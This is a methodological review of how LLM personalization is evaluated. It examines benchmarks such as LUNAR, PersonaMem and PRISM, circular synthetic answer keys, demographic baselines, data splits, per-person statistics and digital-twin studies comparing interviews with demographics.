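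*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated app activity instead of conversation. Its logs cover 12 weeks of purchases, meals, hotels and travel for 150 users. For each user, a language model expanded a real demographic record into a list of interests and habits, then planned the user's weeks and wrote the log entries, using anonymized real logs as a guide. The model under test answers questions such as what to know before boarding a flight. GPT-5.1 judges the answer against a generic one, giving up to 5 points each for coverage and depth of personalization.

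In one example, a traveller asks for boarding tips at 6:42 a.m. Their flight leaves at 8:35, they have just bought sunscreen spray at the airport, and they spent the night in a children's themed hotel room. An answer gets full marks if it warns about aerosols at security, advises on travelling with children and tells them to hurry. Gemini Flash averaged 3.90 across all questions with the complete logs and 2.25 with no user data.

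*VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can connect a person's history to a preference that the history never mentions. The model reads two to four synthetic conversations between a user and a chatbot. In one task, the user then describes something distressing and the model writes a supportive reply. To be correct, the reply must use a strategy for managing emotions that fits the user's most prominent Big Five personality trait. In the other task, the model judges whether the user's leisure interests match the type of work they do.

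The researchers scored the supportive replies on whether the model chose the right strategy and on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference reply. Averaged over the models they tested, strategy accuracy was 21.5% without any history and 24.2% with a summary of it. That 2.7-point gain is small, since a single model's score near 22% on the 128 test cases has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Training on examples lowered accuracy to 18.0% but roughly tripled BLEU, from 3.1 to 9.1, so the trained models would look like the most personalized in the study if BLEU were the only measure.

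PersonalLLM has users but no biographies. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 prompts with eight good responses to each, and scored every response with ten reward models, which are models that predict how much people will like a response. A simulated user is a set of weights on the ten scores:

*user's score = w₁ × score from model 1 + … + w₁₀ × score from model 10*

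The system being tested is given the user's feedback on earlier prompts and can also learn from other users' feedback. It has to produce a response that scores high on this user's formula.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that sum to 1. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread over the ten reward models. Zollo and colleagues use α = 0.05 for much of their analysis, which makes the expected sum of the squared weights (1 + α) / (1 + 10α) = 0.7. This is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 1.4 models. Most simulated users therefore resemble one of ten types, and a system can predict much of what a user prefers by working out their type. That would still be guessing from a group, although the group has nothing to do with age or sex.

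### Which benchmarks allow a demographic baseline?

| Benchmark | Are the users real? | Did each user give their own answers? | Do several users share a group? | Who wrote the answer key? | Can one compute a demographic baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Yes | Yes | Unknown, no demographics | The users | No |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | Yes, in broad groups | The users | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | No | No | No demographic groups | Mixtures of ten reward models | No |
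| PrefEval | No | No | No demographic groups | The benchmark's makers, by assigning preferences | No |
| PersonaMem | No | No | Few among 20 personas, more among 1,000 | GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | Yes, against an invented key |
| PersonaFeedback | No, apart from 20 seed profiles | No | Yes, in broad groups | Nine annotators | Yes, against the annotators' key |
| LUNAR | No, though real logs guided the data | No | Yes, in broad groups | A language model | Only with the original demographic records |
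| VIBE-Bench | No | No | Yes | Researchers and GPT-5 models, following psychological theory | Yes, against an invented key |

Of the eight benchmarks, only PRISM combines real people, their own answers and their demographic profiles. LaMP can show that a user's history helps, and swapping in another user's history can show whether the benefit depends on whose history it is. But LaMP can't show whether the history helps more than a demographic profile would.

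A demographic baseline is still worth computing when the users are invented, because it shows how much of the answer key follows from their demographics. PersonaMem gives models the demographic facts along with the chat sessions, so an evaluator only has to remove the sessions and rerun the test. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) presents its 56 simulated users as too varied for simple demographic rules to be enough. Scoring such rules on its 819 tasks would test that assumption.

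Strangers who write the answer key can only judge what a person with a certain profile would probably like. If nine annotators knew only the age, sex and country of the two 34-year-old Canadian runners, they might all prefer the gentle eight-week schedule, even though the first runner wants just the plan and the second wants evidence. PersonaFeedback's personas are much more detailed, but the same limit applies to any two people who fit one persona. To build the harder levels, Tao and colleagues also dropped pairs of answers on which the annotators agreed too little. This makes the key more reliable but tends to remove the questions on which people with the same profile might reasonably differ.

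In LUNAR, the judge has to imagine replacing the user's data with another person's. If the advice would still hold, the answer can get at most 3 points for depth. The instructions don't specify who the other person is. Suppose an assistant gives one running plan to every 34-year-old woman and another to every 70-year-old man. If the judge imagines replacing one of the women with one of the men, the advice changes, so the answer could avoid the cap even though the assistant treats all the women alike. If the other person had to share the user's demographic profile, the swap would test whether the advice depends on the individual. The judge may also be wrong about what the model would have written for the other person, which is a reason to run the model on the swapped data.

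VIBE-Bench shows that beating a demographic baseline doesn't always mean a model has learned a person. The correct strategy in its emotional-support task depends on a personality trait that the researchers assigned to the user, so knowing the user's age and sex should help very little. But the correct strategies for all users with the same trait come from the same short list. A model with a perfect score would have correctly inferred each user's trait and then applied what is typical of people with that trait. Jiang and colleagues warn that these links between traits and strategies describe populations, not individuals, and that applying them too freely could lead to stereotyping. They recommend using the links only as weak starting assumptions for users who haven't expressed a relevant preference.

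### Circular answer keys

Suppose a language model writes a benchmark persona for a 34-year-old Canadian woman who is taking up running, along with the advice she would like best, which serves as the answer key. The model may invent children, a nervous temperament and a preference for gentle encouragement. If the model being tested associates these traits with women her age, its advice will match the key and be scored as successful personalization.

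If, hypothetically, 40% of such women want gentle encouragement but the first model gives that preference to 80% of its personas, then a system that always predicts it will score 80% on the benchmark but be right for only 40% of real women. Adding more personas from the same model won't correct the score, because the error is in the answer key.

PersonaMem-v2 (Jiang et al.) provides direct evidence on part of this problem because it labels preferences by how stereotypical they are. GPT-5 wrote a preference for a persona, then saw the preference alone and guessed who would hold it. The label depended on whether the guess was close to the original persona or ran against it. Across the models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. The 16-point gap between the extremes is well outside the reported margins of 3 to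 6 points. PersonaMem-v2 interprets the gap as a sign that models rely on what is common in the population instead of on the individual's behaviour.

The same models, given the same kind of history, score much higher when the answer key matches a stereotype. They would appear to understand users about half the time if all the preferences in the benchmark were stereotypical, but only a third of the time if all were anti-stereotypical.

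The benchmark excludes questions that a chatbot could answer correctly without the conversation history. This filter removes questions with obvious answers, but not those a model can answer with a demographic guess, because that guess relies on clues in the history about the user's background.

The gap has other possible causes. GPT-5 may have written clearer hints for preferences that suited the persona, so part of the higher score may reflect better evidence. Since GPT-5 wrote the data and all the models in this comparison came from OpenAI, we also can't tell from the figures whether models do especially well on stereotypes from their own family. The claim that models score higher when they share the stereotypes of whoever wrote the answer key therefore still rests partly on reasoning rather than data. To test it, researchers could have several model families and real people write keys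 for the same personas, then check whether each model scores best on the key from its own family.

Training on synthetic data raises the same doubt. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,000 questions from the PersonaMem-v2 pipeline. It scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 45.6% for the much larger GPT-5-Chat. Qwen3-4B may have become better at reading indirect evidence, or it may have learned how GPT-5 tends to pair people with preferences. Its accuracy on the anti-stereotypical questions would help show which.

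Quality checks can reinforce the problem. In LUNAR, a language model rated each profile for "demographic compatibility", and the average was 4.87 out of 5. Such a check can catch impossible combinations, but it may also give a low score to the many real people whose interests are merely unusual for their age or sex. Real activity logs limited what the generator could invent about when people acted and how much they spent, but the interests still came from the demographic record. With the logs, the gap between synthetic and real spending patterns fell from 0.330 to 0.105, where 0 means identical.

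LUNAR is also circular in a way that doesn't depend on demographics. To write the scoring guide for a question, a language model starts with a generic answer and identifies what information about the user would improve it. The pipeline then finds or creates log entries containing this information. An answer scores well if it draws the same connections between records as the model did. Warning a traveller about the sunscreen spray is sensible by any standard, but an answer may get no credit for a connection that the model missed.

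VIBE-Bench avoids this circularity by taking its links between traits and strategies from published psychology. When GPT-5-mini inferred the links from examples, they differed markedly from those in the answer key. A model therefore can't score well just by sharing a language model's assumptions, but the key still describes types of people rather than individuals.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, changed the scoring instead. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and had them write things such as a dating profile or a description of the user's flat. A judge then checked every claim about the user against the three facts. A claim that relied on a stereotype to go beyond those facts counted as an error, even if it matched the user's full profile, which the model never saw. On average, 10.5% of the models' claims were stereotypes and another 31.1%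 had no basis at all. A benchmark that only compared claims with the full profile would have counted any of these that happened to be true as correct.

### Do simulated users differ as much as real people?

The simplest way to simulate users is persona prompting, in which a model answers on behalf of someone with a given occupation, age or background. Zollo and colleagues describe the resulting preferences as more homogeneous than those of humans. They had a reward model choose among eight responses to each prompt on behalf of 1,000 short persona descriptions, and compared its choices with those of 1,000 PersonalLLM users. One response won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts with persona prompting, compared with about half with the PersonalLLM users. At least five of the eight responses got one or more votes on about 30% of prompts with persona prompting, compared with about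 60% with the PersonalLLM users.

Both populations in that comparison are artificial. It shows that persona prompts produce about half as much variety as mixtures of reward models, but it doesn't show how much real people's choices among the same eight responses would vary. The researchers also compared their simulated population's opinions with those of real demographic groups. On a scale where higher means more similar, it scored between 0.831 and 0.838 for Black people, white people, low earners and high earners, slightly above the language models in the comparison. This test compares whole populations, so it can't show that any simulated user resembles a real individual.

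The survey comparison by Chen and colleagues supports the conclusion about humans more directly, because political views explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in real people's. A much smaller share of the variation in the models' answers was therefore between people with the same political label.

Profiles sometimes make a model's output too varied instead of too uniform. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people in the United States to paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user information, but only 35% of the time in real accounts. The researchers then tried to reproduce this variety with synthetic user profiles, but the recommendations tended to vary even more than in the real accounts.

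The two studies measured different things. In PersonalLLM, a reward model chose among fixed responses, while in the study of real accounts, chatbots wrote their own recommendations, and a chatbot can easily mention a different company for every profile. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of experiments with synthetic personas, found that most poorly matched real populations and the ways people use these systems. A simulated population should therefore be compared with real people on the benchmark's task, and the comparison should include how much people within one group differ.

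## Which data must be held out, and how many people are needed?

Even when real users supply their own answers, a personalization score depends on which of those answers the model was given before the test. Testers can hold out new answers, later answers or whole topics from people whose other answers the model has been given, or they can hold out entire people. The shortcuts a model can still use to score well depend on which split they choose.

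| What the test contains | Shortcuts that still work | How to check for them |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from known users | Recognizing the user by an identifier; copying the answer to a near-duplicate question | Keep related questions on the same side of the split |
| Later answers from known users | Repeating the user's usual answer | Score a rule that always gives each user's most common past answer |
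| New topics from known users | Habits that hold on every topic, such as preferring short replies | Score a rule based on the habit alone |
| New users | Patterns typical of the user's group; the typical answer to each question | Add a demographic baseline or score within groups |

### New answers, later answers and new topics

A model can improve its predictions a lot just by recognizing people. Orlikowski and colleagues gave each rater an arbitrary ID number and included it in the prompt. On new texts rated by known people, the ID improved predictions far more than the rater's age, gender, race and education did, and adding those attributes to the ID didn't help substantially. As expected, the IDs didn't help with new raters. The model had learned about individuals, but only by memorizing how each rater tended to rate, which doesn't show that it could learn about a new person from their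 history.

Near-duplicates are easy to create by accident. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) turned the ratings in PRISM into pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. The median participant supplied 22 pairs but only five conversations. Four rated replies make six pairs, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If a tester splits such pairs at random, some test answers can be deduced from the training pairs, so each conversation should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Reworded versions of the same survey question cause the same problem.

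The test answer can also leak into the user's profile. In the highlighting data of *Personal Salience*, a profile built once per reader and reused would have contained the highlights to be predicted in 31–42% of cases, depending on the task. When the task was to pick out a reader's own highlights from everyone's, the leak raised the score by 0.145, about as much as the genuine advantage of using a reader's own profile instead of another reader's (0.143).

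Splitting the data by time prevents a model from using the future to predict the past, and it tests whether preferences last. But it doesn't stop the model from learning an average for each user. In the news data of Romanova and colleagues, always choosing the most common category is right 47.6% of the time. Choosing each user's most common category from the training data raises that to 67.5%, without using the articles' content. All 323 test users also appeared in the training data. When the researchers tested people who weren't in the training data, it was inconclusive whether a person's own history worked better than a similar user's.

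Holding out topics is a harder test. Romanova and colleagues found that showing the model a user's history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when that history included the article's category, but lowered it by 0.7 points when it didn't. Style may carry over better than subject matter. *PersRM-R1* (2025), which trains a reward model on personal writing style, reports strong results on genres absent from its training data. But a model can also pass a test on held-out topics by learning only that a user always prefers the shorter reply, because that habit applies to any topic.

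### Why new users don't rule out demographic guessing

A model needs some evidence about a new user before it can personalize, so researchers divide each held-out person's data again, using a few examples to adapt the model and the rest to score it. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this with 643 PRISM participants after training on another 643. PAL, an earlier method that describes each user as a mixture of typical preferences, outscored a non-personalized model on known users (70.8% to 64.0%) but scored lower than it on new users (59.0% to 61.0%).

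This test detects memorization of training users but not demographic guessing. The population average and the group deviation are the same for a new user as for the training users in her group. If her first few messages suggest which group she belongs to, a model can predict that group's average. This is usually more accurate than predicting the population average, so the test counts it as successful personalization. To rule this out, the tester has to compare the result with a demographic baseline on the same people, or measure whether the predictions distinguish people within a group.

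A test on new users may still reuse questions from training. In the new-rater test by Orlikowski and colleagues, the same texts could appear in training and testing, so a model could learn how people typically rate each text. The strictest test uses both new people and new questions.

### SynthesizeMe and its demographic baseline

Ryan and colleagues included a demographic baseline when they tested their method, SynthesizeMe. It prompts a language model to guess which of two replies a user preferred and to explain why. It keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses, tries different sets of them on other choices by the same user, and uses the best set to write a description of the user. It then selects a few of the user's past choices as examples. The description and examples go into the prompt of an LLM judge, which predicts the user's remaining choices.

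The researchers assigned 40% of users to training, 10% to tuning and 50% to testing, which left 378 test users from PRISM and 89 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. These are the results on PRISM, where guessing gives 50%:

| Llama model | Judge, no user information | Judge, demographic profile | Judge, best version of SynthesizeMe | Fine-tuned, non-personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
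| 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 64.3% |
| 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% | 63.5% |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. Their largest model supports this, with a gap of 3.9 points. For the 8B model the gap is 1.2 points, about the size of each score's margin of error, and for the 3B model demographics did better. The comparison also slightly favours SynthesizeMe because its best version was chosen after seeing the results. *P-GenRM* (2026) finds that demographics add less than one point to the accuracy of 8B and 70B judges on PRISM, which is consistent with Ryan and colleagues' conclusion.

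The written descriptions contributed little. The 57.8% came from the past choices alone. Given only the descriptions, the 70B judge scored 53.8%, slightly below its score with no user information. GPT-4o-mini also compared each description with what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. It rated 56% of the 70B model's descriptions a strong match, but it also rated 46–47% a strong match when the statement came from a random other participant, so most of what matched was apparently true of many people.

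On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe raised the 70B judge from 56.7% to 62.0%. That dataset has no demographic profiles, so it is unknown how much of the gain they would have produced.

The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a model trained on people's choices, with no information about whose choice it was predicting. It beat every personalized judge by a wide margin. It had the advantage of training on the unfiltered datasets, which included choices by the test users that were not part of the test. The filters also made the task hard for judges by keeping pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. But adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the fine-tuned model changed its PRISM accuracy by only −1.6 to +0.5 points, depending on the version.

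### Personalized reward models on unseen raters

Other researchers have tested personalized reward models on PRISM participants whose choices were absent from training. LoRe learns a few scoring functions that all users share and fits only a set of weights for each new user. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure but trains the starting weights so that a few examples are enough to adjust them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also tracks the model's uncertainty about each user. The table gives accuracy on unseen participants.

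| Study | Non-personalized | PAL | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% | LoRe |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 61.4% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | 60.2% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

The studies use different base models, so results are comparable only within a row. LoRe beat the non-personalized model by 10 points in its own paper but scored below it in the other two, so I would not rely on the 71%. The two newer methods beat a non-personalized model by 1.0 and 1.4 points. A demographic profile could account for gains of that size, and neither study compares its method with one.

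Another reason to doubt the gain in Cai and colleagues is that much of the advantage over the standard model may come from how they train their model rather than from personalization. Their method combines two scoring functions, and they describe the improvement over using one as slight. The one-function version is in effect non-personalized, because a user's weight can't change which reply scores higher unless it is negative.

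### The adaptation curve

An adaptation curve plots the score for new users against the number of observations the model has from each of them. If the model relies on group membership, the score improves quickly until the model has identified the user's group, then stays flat because later messages add no information about the group. The score keeps improving with more observations if the model is learning about the individual.

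How long a personalized model keeps improving as it sees more of a person's answers depends on how noisy those answers are. The partial-pooling weight, *n* / (*n* + *k*), is also the share of the lasting differences between people in the same group that a model can predict from *n* observations per person. Noisier answers make *k* larger, so the model needs more observations to predict the same share.

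| Observations per person | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group guess | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual learning, clear answers (*k* = 1) | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Individual learning, noisy answers (*k* = 10) | 0% | 9% | 29% | 47% | 80% |

The shape of an ordinary accuracy curve isn't enough to distinguish individual learning from a group guess. When a person's answers are clear, accuracy jumps early and then flattens in both cases. A slow rise is ambiguous too, since a model may need many messages to recognize someone's group. Giving the model the demographic profile from the start removes most of this ambiguity, because any later rise must come from something the profile didn't contain.

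Published curves rarely start at zero examples. Bose and colleagues found that PAL and another earlier method, VPL, barely improved with more examples because their internal descriptions of the user hardly changed. A method can fail to use the evidence in this way without relying on demographics. Cai and colleagues found steady gains for every method they plotted. The uncertainty-based method had its largest lead over PAL, 1.9 points, after just one example. Because the lead was largest at the start, it may reflect a better default guess about new people, but the curve has no point at zero examples to test this.

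Ryan and colleagues report that SynthesizeMe gains about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena for each preference added between 2 and 15. But each point on their curve includes only users with at least that many preferences, so the group of users changes as the amount of data grows, and frequent users may be easier to predict. Testing the same people at every point would show whether the added preferences produce the gain. In *Personal Salience*, most of the signal for readers with at least 100 earlier highlights came from the first few dozen, after which the curve levelled off.

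*User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (Saha and Choudhury, 2025) comes closest to the right set of conditions. Its models were given demographics, up to 20 past films or songs, or both. But they had to predict the combined choices of everyone who fitted the description, so the results can't show that a model has learned an individual.

### What "When Personalization Meets Reality" measured

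A personalized system should be judged on more than accuracy. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, using four criteria: performance for known users, adaptation to new ones, fairness to users with minority preferences, and side effects on the model's other abilities. P-SOUPS has six invented users with deliberately opposed tastes, and PersonalLLM has eight simulated users. TL;DR has real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the study used data from the five people who had rated the most.

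For known users, the best method learned a vector for each person and the preferences all users shared. It beat a separate model for each user by up to 6%. Where users disagreed strongly, methods differed by as much as 36%. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, nearly all methods performed about equally. Its users disagreed on 49% of pairs, compared with 100% in P-SOUPS, so there was much less to personalize.

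To test how well each method adapts to a new user, the researchers gave it 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a new simulated user in PersonalLLM. A method called GPO, trained to predict choices from a handful of examples, performed almost as well as models trained on a user's full data. Using the model of the most similar known user was only marginally better than not personalizing. Real users are unlikely to supply even 30 pairs and, unlike the simulated users, they sometimes contradict themselves.

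Fairness was measured for each user separately. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The non-personalized model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model captured them, and the method with the best average captured them only in part. An average over eight users would have hidden these differences. Personalization also had serious side effects on the two synthetic datasets, cutting models' scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. On TL;DR, those scores stayed largely stable.

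Dong and colleagues have only five to eight users per dataset, so they can compare methods on those users but can't estimate how well any method works for people in general. Their 179,000 TL;DR judgments don't help with this, because they come from five people.

### Why the person is the unit of analysis

The test measures whether a model can learn people, so each person counts as one trial, however many answers they give. Suppose 10 heavy users supply 200 test answers each and 90 light users supply 10 each. A model that is right 80% of the time for the heavy users and 50% for the light users scores 71% if the tester pools all answers, but 53% if the tester averages by person. Cai and colleagues average by person, while the uncertainty-based study pools all answers.

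Pooling also makes results look too certain. If *N* people each give *m* answers, and the model's successes on one person's answers correlate at *ρ*, the data are worth roughly

*N* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. Bose and colleagues tested on 20 unseen TL;DR raters with about 2,000 pairs each. If *ρ* were just 0.05, those 40,000 pairs would be worth about 400, and the standard error would be ten times larger than a naive calculation gives. Repeating the experiment with 20 random splits, as both they and Cai and colleagues did, doesn't add people. Each split reshuffles the same 40 raters.

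Resampling by user, known as a cluster bootstrap, gives an honest margin of error:

1. From *N* test users, draw *N* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers of each person drawn, and score the personalized model and the baseline on them.
3. Record the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

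When many people answer the same questions, the questions need to be resampled as well as the people. *Personal Salience* checks its results by resampling documents and, separately, users. Romanova and colleagues resample training runs as well as users, because retraining a model can change the results as much as changing the method. When they repeated one training run with identical settings, accuracy changed by one point.

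Scores for single users need many answers each. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance alone. Cai and colleagues report 37.9% accuracy on the worst-served 10% of PRISM users, even with their own method, and treat such users as hard to learn, but chance could produce a similar figure. To find out which users are really badly served, researchers would have to pick the lowest scorers on one set of answers and score them on another.

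### How many people are enough?

A standard calculation for correlations uses Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(*N* − 3). For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level, in a two-sided test, the number of people is

*N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3

A within-group correlation of 0.15 gives *z* = 0.151 and requires *N* = 347 people. A correlation of 0.10 requires 783 people, 0.20 requires 194, and 0.30 requires 85.

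These figures assume a single group. Subtracting each group's average requires about one more person for each additional group, so 20 groups would need about 366 people, which is a small increase. Very fine groupings need many more. If all 480 profiles in the earlier example of age, sex, ethnicity and education had members, the study would need about 826 people, and anyone alone in their group would contribute nothing.

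Noisy answers raise the number of people needed further. Suppose predictions correlate at 0.15 with people's settled preferences, but a person's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at only 0.5. The predictions' correlation with a single answer then falls to 0.106, so the study needs about 700 people. Averaging four equivalent answers per person reduces this to about 430, but even unlimited questions could not reduce it below 347.

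Small gains in accuracy are even harder to detect. Comparing two models on the same people requires *N* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)² people, where *d* is the average gain and *s* is the standard deviation of the gain from person to person. If *s* were 15 points, detecting a one-point gain would take about 1,760 people. PRISM has fewer people than that, and the studies that hold out half of its eligible participants test on about 643.

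## Does a person's own data predict better than their demographics?

The most direct test is to have a model predict the same answers several times, with more information about the person each time. The model first gets no information about the person, then a demographic profile, and then that profile plus the person's own data, such as earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. The person also answers the same questions again later, and the agreement between the two sets of answers, called test-retest agreement, serves as the upper benchmark.

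The most important comparison here is between predictions from the demographic profile and predictions from the person's own data, because it shows what the model has learned about the individual beyond a demographic guess.

Retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a model can in principle beat it. Suppose the first runner says no nine times out of ten when asked whether she wants evidence with her plan. Two independent answers from her will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts no will be right 90% of the time.

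### Digital twins in 19 new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions, mostly about their personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Of these people, 1,784 then took part in at least one of 19 new studies, and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions on each person's behalf. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring algorithms. The researchers had preregistered the studies, fixing the outcomes and the basic analysis in advance.

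They measure accuracy by taking the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's, dividing it by the range of the scale, and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, which has a range of 6, an answer that is off by one point scores 0.833.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
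| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. They did improve the correlation, which can happen when a model gets better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. Squaring the correlations suggests that the predictions captured roughly 2% of the variation with demographics and 4% with all the data. A model with no information about the participants still had a correlation of 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the wording.

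Outcomes also vary widely around the average. On a question about feeling a lack of control, personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555.

Peng and colleagues also measured the average distance between sets of answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The full twins' answers were 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers, 0.175 from the answers of the model with no information, and 0.252 from the people's own answers. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping, since the full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' than to the people's own.

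These distances alone don't show that the model neglected the personal data, because good predictions stay near the group average when there is little evidence of how the person differs from it. Even an ideal model's answers would be closer to the person's answers than to a correct demographic guess only if the model explained more than half of the variation within groups, which requires a within-group correlation above about 0.71.

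For outcomes with enough participants, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the same personal data used to build the twins. Even with 650 other participants' answers to the same question as training data, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins were therefore close to the demographic guess partly because the earlier answers revealed little about these outcomes.

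### Interviews and the General Social Survey

Personal data helped much more in a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics. The participants then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

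The 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person. The researchers never gave the model the answer it had to predict. When they gave it survey data, they removed the GSS questions it was answering and, for personality, every question about the trait it was predicting. GSS accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the person's exactly. The other two columns give the average error, so lower is better.

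| What the model knew | GSS accuracy | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Economic games error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Sample's commonest or average answer, no model | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
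| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the GSS, the demographic profile did only about one point better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding interviews and surveys closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic profile's score and how well people matched their own earlier answers when retested. The paragraph participants wrote about themselves didn't help, even though it described their background and personality.

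The demographic score might be low because the model uses demographics badly. To check this, the researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions so that it could learn how demographics relate to each answer. The trained model scored 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and surveys, a gain of 13 points, which is about the same as without the training. This is the study's best evidence that the personal data carried information about individuals beyond the five attributes in the profile (age, gender, race, ideology and party).

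Correlation can make personality predictions look more accurate than they are. When Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the simulated ones, the demographic profile achieved 0.73, mainly because most people share the same typical pattern across the five traits. Its average error was 0.65, no better than predicting the sample's average score for everyone. Interviews and surveys improved the predictions on both measures, raising the correlation to 0.86 and reducing the average error to 0.47.

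Personal data also made accuracy more even across some groups. With demographics alone, GSS accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own retest agreement. The gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points. Differences by race were small in every condition and did not shrink.

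Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and did the initial analyses before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards. They preregistered the comparison between interviews and demographics, but not the conditions that used survey answers or the trained models.

### Does the model agree with the person or the stereotype?

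Park and colleagues adapted a test from Peng and colleagues that measures how often a simulation gives the same answer as the real person, and how often it gives the same answer as a second simulation given only the person's demographics. Subtracting one percentage from the other shows whether the first simulation agrees more with the person or with the demographics-only simulation.

Simulations built from the short self-descriptions leaned 15.6 points toward the demographic prediction, while those built from interviews and surveys leaned 3.6 points toward the person (95% confidence interval: 1.1 to 6.1).

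A model that always repeated the demographic prediction would lean about 40 points toward it, because it would match that prediction every time and the person's answers about 60% of the time. People's own retest answers would lean roughly 19 points toward the person, assuming they match the demographic prediction about as often as the original answers did. A lean of 3.6 points toward the person is therefore about three quarters of the way from pure demographic guessing to people's own retest answers.

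This test is hard to pass for the same reason as the comparison of distances, so a lean toward the person is good evidence of individual signal, but a lean toward the stereotype is weak evidence that a model disregards the individual. For the short self-descriptions, however, the accuracy scores show that the descriptions added nothing to demographics.

In a similar check with 200 participants, the researchers compared each simulation with one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the no-information simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the no-information simulation less often (64%) and with the real person more often (73%).

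Simulated attitudes still follow political ideology more closely than real ones do. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those with interviews and surveys. This looks like leftover stereotyping, but accurate predictions would show it too. A prediction leaves out the unpredictable part of people's answers, so the pattern tied to ideology makes up more of what remains. For the best possible predictions from data that includes ideology,

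*correlation of predictions with ideology = correlation of answers with ideology / correlation of predictions with answers*

On GSS questions with ordered answers, the simulations that used interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers. The formula then gives 0.26 / 0.64, or about 0.41, so the observed 0.38 is no higher than good predictions would produce.

### Why did the economic games show no gain?

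In the games, participants decided how much money to give away, entrust to someone else or contribute to a group. More personal data did not reduce the error, and none of the simulations clearly beat predicting the average choice for everyone.

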